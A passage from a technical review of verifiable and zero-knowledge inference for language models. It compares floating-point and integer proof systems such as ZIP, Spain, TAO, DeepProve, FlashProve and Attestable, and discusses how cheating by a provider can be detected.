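3. Normalize the sum to 1.0326 × 10². The prover has to show that the new leading number lies between 1 and 10.
4. Round it to 1.03 × 10². The prover has to show that it dropped less than half a unit, and there is a separate rule for exact ties.

With a fixed scale of 0.01, the same sum is 9,870 + 456 = 10,326, which takes one field operation. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites floating-point circuits that use 2,456 logic gates for an addition in FP32 and 15,637 in double precision, a 64-bit format. A multiplication takes 8,854 gates in FP32 and 44,899 in double precision.

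Floating-point provers also lose a shortcut for checking matrix products, called Freivalds' algorithm. To check that C is the product of A and B, a verifier picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes on the order of n² multiplications, compared with n³ for recomputing the product. In exact arithmetic, the two sides always agree if C is right and almost never agree if it is wrong.

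Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang explain in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that rounding breaks this check. On a machine with two significant digits, let A be the row (1, 1) and B the column (10, 0.4). The exact product is 10.4, which the machine rounds to C = 10. With r = 3, A(Br) is 30 + 1.2 = 31.2, which rounds to 31, but Cr is 30. The check would reject a correct result, so the prover has to prove each multiplication and addition individually.

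Both problems probably contribute to the gap that Yoon and colleagues found for one block of Qwen2.5-14B. Proving the block takes an extrapolated 34 hours per token in floating point, compared with 95 seconds in integers. Proving all 48 blocks in floating point would take about 67 days per token. For one of the largest matrices, with 5,120 inputs and 13,824 outputs, their figures work out to about 0.46 milliseconds for each multiplication and addition in floating point and 0.3 microseconds in integers. The floating-point prover also needed 73 to 139 times as much memory.

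### ZIP: double precision with a tolerance

Riasi and colleagues built ZIP, a system that proves inference in double precision. For matrix products, it uses the same floating-point circuit that Yoon and colleagues timed. It adds a way to prove nonlinear functions with fewer constraints, the equations that a prover has to satisfy. Proving one GELU directly would take an estimated 6.8 million constraints, while ZIP uses 5,830.

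ZIP first approximates the function with a few polynomials, each covering one interval of inputs, and publishes their coefficients in a small table, with 70 entries for GELU. For an input x, the prover then

1. computes the function's value y in ordinary double precision and passes it to the next layer,
2. shows that it has taken one complete polynomial p from the table and that x lies in its interval,
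3. evaluates p(x) in floating point inside the proof,
4. shows that |y − p(x)| ≤ δ · |p(x)|, where δ is a fixed tolerance.

The last condition holds exactly when (δ · p(x))² is at least (y − p(x))², so the prover only has to show that the first square minus the second isn't negative.

An honest prover passes on y rather than p(x), so the polynomial's error does not affect the computation. A dishonest prover can pass on any value within the tolerance, as Riasi and colleagues acknowledge. The tolerance is 0.0009 for two functions related to ReLU, 0.009 for the exponential and the reciprocal square root, and 0.09 for GELU. If the polynomial gives 0.84, the proof accepts any GELU output between about 0.76 and 0.92. Double precision's accuracy of about 16 decimal digits therefore applies only to what an honest prover computes. A 16-bit lookup table over a suitable range limits a dishonest prover's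 choice of GELU output far more tightly.

| Network | Parameters | Task | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 with GELU | 60,000 | Handwritten digits | 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| mini-BERT | 11 million | Positive or negative film reviews | 37 hours | 51 minutes |

The time for LeNet-5 depends on allowing a small tolerance in the matrix products. Without it, the proof takes 40 minutes. In mini-BERT, the linear layers take 34.5 of the 37 hours, so speeding up the nonlinear functions further would hardly help. These functions are still slow compared with those in fixed-point systems. ZIP takes 240 milliseconds for one GELU, while Riasi and colleagues quote 0.38 and 0.025 milliseconds for two systems that use whole numbers.

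They justify this overhead on grounds of accuracy. Mini-BERT scored 85.65% in double precision and 77.14% in fixed point, and a network that estimates age from face photographs didn't converge in fixed point. But they don't give the number of bits in the fixed-point versions, and ZKTorch's 10-bit BERT lost less than one point on a different task, so the 8.5-point loss probably reflects a crude conversion. The failure to converge is a training problem and gives little evidence about the effect of rounding a network after training.

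### The same model gives different floating-point results

A proof in double precision doesn't match a model served in BF16, which rounds far more coarsely. ZIP's result should therefore be closer to the ideal function than to a BF16 server's output, and ZIP and the server can choose different tokens when the top scores are nearly tied.

A proof about the BF16 computation has to specify more than the number format. Badash and colleagues report that 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 comes to 0 on NVIDIA's L40S GPU and 0.0020 on its A100. They also found that the matrix units of both GPU generations add numbers the same way, so the difference may come from the software that arranges the sum.

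These matrix units, called tensor cores, add a group of products without rounding each addition to the nearest number. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), they align the products to the largest exponent, cut off the digits that fall outside a fixed window, add what remains as integers and truncate the total. Suppose a machine with three decimal digits adds 98.7, 0.06 and 0.06. Rounding after each step gives 98.8 and then 98.9. Aligning all three numbers first and cutting off the extra digits gives 98.7. The exact sum is 98.82.

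The results vary between set-ups, but they are rarely random. Cankaya ran two common serving programs without any special settings and got identical results, bit for bit, whenever these conditions stayed the same:

- the model of GPU,
- the weights and their number format,
- the way the provider divides the model among GPUs,
- the software versions,
- the number of requests in the batch.

The results depended on the number of other requests in the batch but not on their text. Changing the version of NVIDIA's software libraries had a larger effect, shifting the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B by 1% to 5%. Repeated runs gave the same results except with some programs for unpacking integer weights, in which parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

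An ordinary processor can reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly if the conditions are known. Badash and colleagues fed tensor cores specially chosen numbers to find out their order of addition, internal precision and rounding. Their simulator then matched every matrix product they tested on three generations of GPU, including products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Cankaya extended this to a complete pass through Qwen3-4B, which required copying details such as the chip's approximation of the exponential. The emulator reads that approximation from a 4-gigabyte table with an entry for every 32-bit input. In one test of an attention block with 4,000 tokens, all 71 million values matched.

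An auditor can use such an emulator to recheck a random sample of a provider's work. If the provider misreports 0.1% of its records, rechecking 3,200 of them has a 96% chance of catching it. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens would take about three server processors a day, and that emulating the rounding would multiply this by at least ten. The auditor needs the weights, so rechecking can't replace a proof when the weights are secret. But the emulator makes the floating-point model a single, well-defined function, which a proof could in principle cover.

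### A proof machine for BF16

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a virtual machine with built-in circuits that would prove BF16 and FP32 operations directly. Such a machine runs other programs and proves that it ran them correctly. The team designed theirs to verify the training of large models, but its circuits for matrix products would also apply to inference.

They estimate that each paired multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150, but they haven't measured it. At that rate, checking a single matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B for 2,048 tokens would take about 50 trillion constraints. This would take roughly 14 hours at the speed they assume for 1,024 GPUs, a billion constraints per second.

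The proposed machine therefore checks only a random sample of each product's entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the probability that a sample of 4,605 misses them all is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. Passing the check is good evidence that no one skipped a large part of a training run. It is weaker evidence that a single answer is correct, because that matrix product has 33.6 million entries and a sample of 4,605 has only about a 1 in 7,300 chance of including a particular wrong entry.

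The circuits are also designed for a GPU that adds products one after another and rounds each sum to the nearest number. Tensor cores do neither, so the machine would probably reject many honest results from an A100. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognize that each type of GPU would need its own circuit and list this as an open problem. The trainer would also have to make its GPUs add in a fixed order, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests with a 7-billion-parameter model.

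### Proving that every step is nearly right

A proof can also allow for rounding instead of reproducing it. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, in *Spain*, a 2026 paper, write each step as an equation over fractions and prove that every equation holds approximately. If a computation has m constraints, the proved statement is that there are intermediate values, consistent with the given input and output, for which

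|aᵢ · bᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every i from 1 to m.

Here aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ are weighted sums of the values in the computation, and ε is a tolerance that both sides accept in advance.

This greatly reduces the work of proving many operations. To prove the division z = x/y exactly, the prover must supply a remainder and show that it is small enough, which takes dozens of constraints. Spain only requires y · z to be within ε of x. To prove that x is at least as large as y, the prover supplies a number t whose square is within ε of x − y. No such t exists if x is smaller than y by more than ε, because squares are never negative. Spain can also use an approximate version of Freivalds' algorithm to check matrix products, since a small mismatch no longer counts as an error.

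Smallness isn't defined in a finite field, so Spain needs an extra step to check that errors are small. The prover commits to all the intermediate values as fractions, then states the sum of the squared errors over all the constraints. The verifier checks that this sum is at most ε². If the sum is correct, no single error can exceed ε. The verifier then chooses a large random prime, and the prover shows that the stated sum is correct modulo that prime. A false sum would almost certainly fail, because the prover couldn't know the prime when it committed to the values.

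This method requires an honest prover to be more accurate than the proof guarantees. If all m errors are equally large, each must be below ε/√m, which is 8,192 times smaller than ε for 67 million constraints. For GPT-2, ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, and the prover computes in a 128-bit floating-point format to meet this tolerance. The rounding errors of a BF16 or FP32 run would far exceed it, so the provider can't prove the values its GPU computed when it served the reply. Like ZIP, Spain proves a computation that is closer to the ideal function than to the served model.

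The guarantee also applies to each operation, not to the final output. DeStefano and colleagues leave the accumulated error to numerical analysis, so the problem of errors growing from layer to layer returns.

They compared costs for GPT-2 with 32 input tokens, using a single processor thread:

| Arithmetic in the proof | Proving | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Integers (zkGPT) | 64 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
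| Approximate equations (Spain) | 750 seconds | 78 seconds |
| FP32, estimated | 45 hours | 5.7 hours |

The FP32 row is extrapolated from smaller artificial examples because the full set of constraints was too large to run. Spain is about 200 times faster than this estimate and about 12 times slower than the integer proof. Running GPT-2 takes 0.44 seconds. Checking one proof takes much longer, but the verifier can check 16 runs together in 79 seconds. Spain isn't zero-knowledge, so it doesn't protect secret weights.

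### Settling disputes without a full proof

TAO uses disputes instead of proofs. The provider runs the model on its GPU as usual, publishes a commitment to the input and output, and puts down a deposit. Anyone who recomputes the result and finds too large a difference can start a dispute within a set period. If nobody does, the result stands.

The provider then splits the computation into parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger names the first part whose output differs too much from its own, and the two repeat the process within that part until a single operation remains. With ten parts per round, finding one operation among 1,000 takes three rounds. Checking that operation against its worst-case rounding bound may settle the dispute. If it doesn't, a committee recomputes the operation and votes, using tighter limits based on differences measured between GPUs.

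For Qwen3-8B, Yao and colleagues measured an added delay of 0.3% when nobody disputes the result. In tests on four models and four types of GPU, no honest run exceeded the measured limits, and none of the attacks designed to stay within them succeeded.

TAO's protection requires that someone with comparable hardware recompute results often enough to deter cheating, and that most of the committee be honest. Challengers also need the weights, so TAO mainly suits open models. Because TAO accepts any result within the limits, two honest providers can return different tokens for the same prompt and both be accepted.

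## Serving the quantized network that is proved

A provider can also remove the difference between the served and proved networks by serving the quantized network itself. The proof then covers the network that generated the reply. If the provider instead keeps its floating-point server and uses the quantized network only to check finished replies, the check fails wherever the two networks choose different tokens.

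### Checking a finished reply in one pass

Generating a reply takes one pass through the network for each new token. For a 100-token prompt and a 500-token reply, reprocessing all the earlier tokens on every pass would mean processing 174,750 token positions. Servers avoid this by storing intermediate results for the earlier tokens, but a proof would then have to show that every step read the right stored values. Gailly and colleagues avoid both problems in DeepProve by checking the finished reply in one pass over about 600 positions.

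This works because a language model's scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. The prover feeds in the prompt and the reply together and gets the scores for every position at once. Let zᵢ(v) be the score of token v given the prompt and the first i − 1 tokens of the reply, and let yᵢ be the reply's i-th token. The proof shows that

zᵢ(yᵢ) ≥ zᵢ(v) for every token v and every i from 1 to n,

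with a fixed rule for ties. The check at i = 1 shows that the network would have generated y₁ from the prompt. Given y₁, the check at i = 2 shows that it would have generated y₂, and so on to the end of the reply.

The argument depends on one pass over the whole text giving the same scores as step-by-step generation. Integer sums are the same in any order, but a floating-point server may round differently in the two cases. The scores can also differ if a scale depends on the largest activation in the whole text, because a later token can then change how the network rounds the activations of earlier tokens, which were generated without it. Static scales and scales that depend on a single token's activations avoid this problem.

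Ordinary servers already use a similar check to save time. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass (vLLM, 2026).

### Rules for tokens that don't match

Suppose the floating-point server scores "large" at 8.31 and "big" at 8.29, so it sends "large". The quantized network scores them at 8.27 and 8.30, so "big" ranks first and the check fails even though the provider was honest. The mismatch doesn't carry over to later tokens, because the checker continues from the tokens in the reply rather than from the quantized network's top-scoring tokens. But if the rule requires every token to have the top score, one mismatch is enough to fail the reply.

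That rule gives the strongest guarantee, since the reply must be exactly the one the quantized network would have generated, but it is impractical for a floating-point server. All 15 replies in Helcig and colleagues' comparison contained at least one disagreement, so none would have passed. Song sets a target of at most one failed proof in about a million honest replies. To guarantee that for 500-token replies, mismatches would have to be rarer than about one token in 500 million.

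A tolerance on the scores makes the rule easier to satisfy. The proof then shows that each token's score is at most τ below the highest score:

maxᵥ zᵢ(v) − zᵢ(yᵢ) ≤ τ.

If no score differs between the networks by more than d, a tolerance τ of 2d is enough to accept every honest reply, for the same reason that a margin above 2d makes a decision safe. In the example, the gap is 0.03, so a tolerance of 0.1 would accept "large". Nobody has proved a useful value of d for a large language model, so a developer would have to choose τ from measurements and expect some honest replies to be rejected occasionally.

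The tolerance also gives a dishonest server some freedom. If one position in ten has two acceptable tokens, a 500-token reply has about 50 such positions, which allow roughly 10¹⁵ acceptable replies. An attacker who controls the server could send whichever reply suits its purpose. A provider could also generate the text with a cheaper model and then make the proof with the advertised one. This does no harm under the exact rule, because the customer receives the same text either way, but with a tolerance the text may differ.

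A system can also let some tokens break the rule entirely. Song's FlashProve-Next checks only a random sample of the generated tokens, and at the default limit a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Such a proof is evidence that the provider did not replace the model wholesale, but it gives little protection against an attacker who changes one important word.

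If the quantized network generates the reply, the exact rule works without any tolerance. Solberg built a serving engine for Sable's integer function, and a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in that engine. A small floating-point model could still draft tokens for speculative decoding, as long as the integer network made the final choice of each one.

### Random sampling

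When a service samples its tokens at random, checking that each token had the highest score no longer verifies the output. Showing that a token had some chance of being drawn is also not enough, because almost every token does.

When a model samples its tokens at random, the proof has to cover the random choice. One method divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, each as long as one token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains a random number u. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, u = 0.62 selects the second token, whose interval runs from 0.50 to 0.80. The prover shows that u came from an agreed seed and falls in the selected token's interval.

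A provider that chooses the seed could keep trying new ones until the network gave an answer the provider liked. An opening token with a probability of 1% would turn up after about 100 attempts on average. Sable derives its seed from a number that the client supplies. FlashProve-Next commits the provider to a sampling rule and key, but the provider also contributes a number of its own, and Song doesn't try to stop it from trying different values.

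A floating-point server and the quantized network can choose different tokens even when they share a seed. Suppose the floating-point model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.25, and the quantized network gives them 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The total variation distance is only 0.01, so perfectly coordinated draws would differ 1% of the time. But all three boundaries between the intervals move by 0.01, so the networks choose different tokens for 3% of the values of u. With a large vocabulary, small shifts can add up over many more boundaries. If the server samples from the quantized network instead, the boundaries are identical and the exact rule works again.

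Of the integer systems discussed here, only Sable covers sampling. DeepProve's proofs end with the choice of the highest-scoring token, and FlashProve doesn't check sampling.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on November 2, 2026. The company described the work as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

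The team started with a third party's 4-bit weights for Llama 4 Maverick and converted them into an integer network with lookup tables for the nonlinear steps. Maverick is a mixture of experts, and each expert layer sends a token to one shared expert and one of 128 others. The proof also covers the choice of expert, so a near-tie between experts can matter as much as a near-tie between tokens.

*17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese press account of the technical report, describes a server that sends its reply first and separate hardware that then recomputes the text in integers and makes the proof. The reply can therefore come from an ordinary server whose arithmetic differs from the proof's integer arithmetic, a difference that 孙 lists among the system's limitations.

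By default, a FlashProve proof shows that a single token, the one that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens, has the highest score. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but Solberg notes that its criterion is looser than greedy choice.

The speed of 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU counts every token in the window, including the prompt. A batch of 24 windows takes about 223 seconds, and the default setting checks one output token per window, or roughly one every nine seconds. Checking every reply token took no measurably longer and covered about 39 reply tokens per second. Proving is also faster when many requests are batched together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports about 17 tokens per second for one request at a time and 123 for a batch of 64, although the larger batch was unreliable on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

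FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. The baseline is an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick on eight H100s, and it counts only the time to read the text, not to generate a reply. Generation usually takes more GPU time per token than reading, so the ratio would probably be lower if the baseline included generating a long reply.

Solberg reports that the integer network's top token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text from WikiText-2, and that FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmark. The 16-bit model is presumably Meta's original release, in which case these figures combine the effects of the 4-bit weights and the conversion to integers. On similar text, a floating-point server would fail the default check for about one token in 11 to 15, though probably less often on its own replies.

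FlashProve also has limitations that better numerical agreement wouldn't remove:

- The prompt and reply together can't exceed 1,024 tokens.
- A customer may act on a tampered reply before the proof arrives.
- A reply that the server cut short passes as a complete shorter reply.
- Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match, as Pogorelec reports.

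### Attestable

Attestable combines floating-point and integer arithmetic. According to its technical post, quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company proves "all non-linear operations in floating points" and quantizes matrix multiplications to integers. Elsewhere, the post specifies 8-bit integers with dynamic scales. The post calls the integer products the system's only limitation, but also lists a limit of 16,000 tokens.

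It makes sense to use integers for the matrix products, because floating-point proofs take the most time there, and floating point for the nonlinear functions, because coarse lookup tables can ruin a model's accuracy. Attestable's arithmetic also resembles ordinary 8-bit serving, so a provider might be able to serve exactly the network it proves, if its server and the proof round the floating-point steps identically.

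| | Sable | FlashProve | Attestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B |
| Matrix products in the proof | Integers | Integers | Integers |
| Nonlinear functions in the proof | Integers | Integers | Floating point |
| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens | About 16,000 tokens |
| GPU | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 | H100 |
| Tokens per second, one long text | 41 | – | 53 |
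| Tokens per second, batch | 65 (4 texts) | 110 (24 texts) | 77 (4 texts) |

The evidence for Attestable is much weaker than for the other two systems. The company calls its benchmarks "alpha results", and noze found that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests. noze's list of the published figures includes no accuracy measurement.

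### Quality and repeated evaluations

Serving the quantized network exposes users to any quality lost in quantization. For Sable's two Qwen3 models, the loss is less than two points on MMLU and GSM8K. Token mismatches alone are not enough to estimate the loss for FlashProve's version of Maverick.

Providers also have to repeat the floating-point model's evaluations on the network that users receive. Publishers of compressed models already do some of this. RedHatAI (2026), for example, compared its 4-bit version of Gemma 4 31B with the unquantized model on several tasks. A provable network needs new tests whenever its scales or tables change, even if its weights stay the same, because changing a table's range alone can ruin a model. A provider that serves the quantized network only to customers who want proofs has two models to evaluate.

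The new results are easier to reproduce, because an evaluator who runs the integer function with a user's prompt and seed gets the same reply the user got. Thinking Machines Lab points out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that floating-point services often can't guarantee the same reply, even when they always take the most probable token.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining proofs of a model's outputs on a whole dataset into a certificate of its score. Constantin reports that Anthropic sees a similar use for FlashProve, which could let outside evaluators confirm that they are testing the model being served.

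Solberg's figures for a 4,096-token proof are 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving an evaluation with 10,000 replies of that length would cost about $640 and take one GPU about eleven days. This would work only for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but its limit of 1,024 tokens rules out evaluations with long documents or agents that work through many steps.
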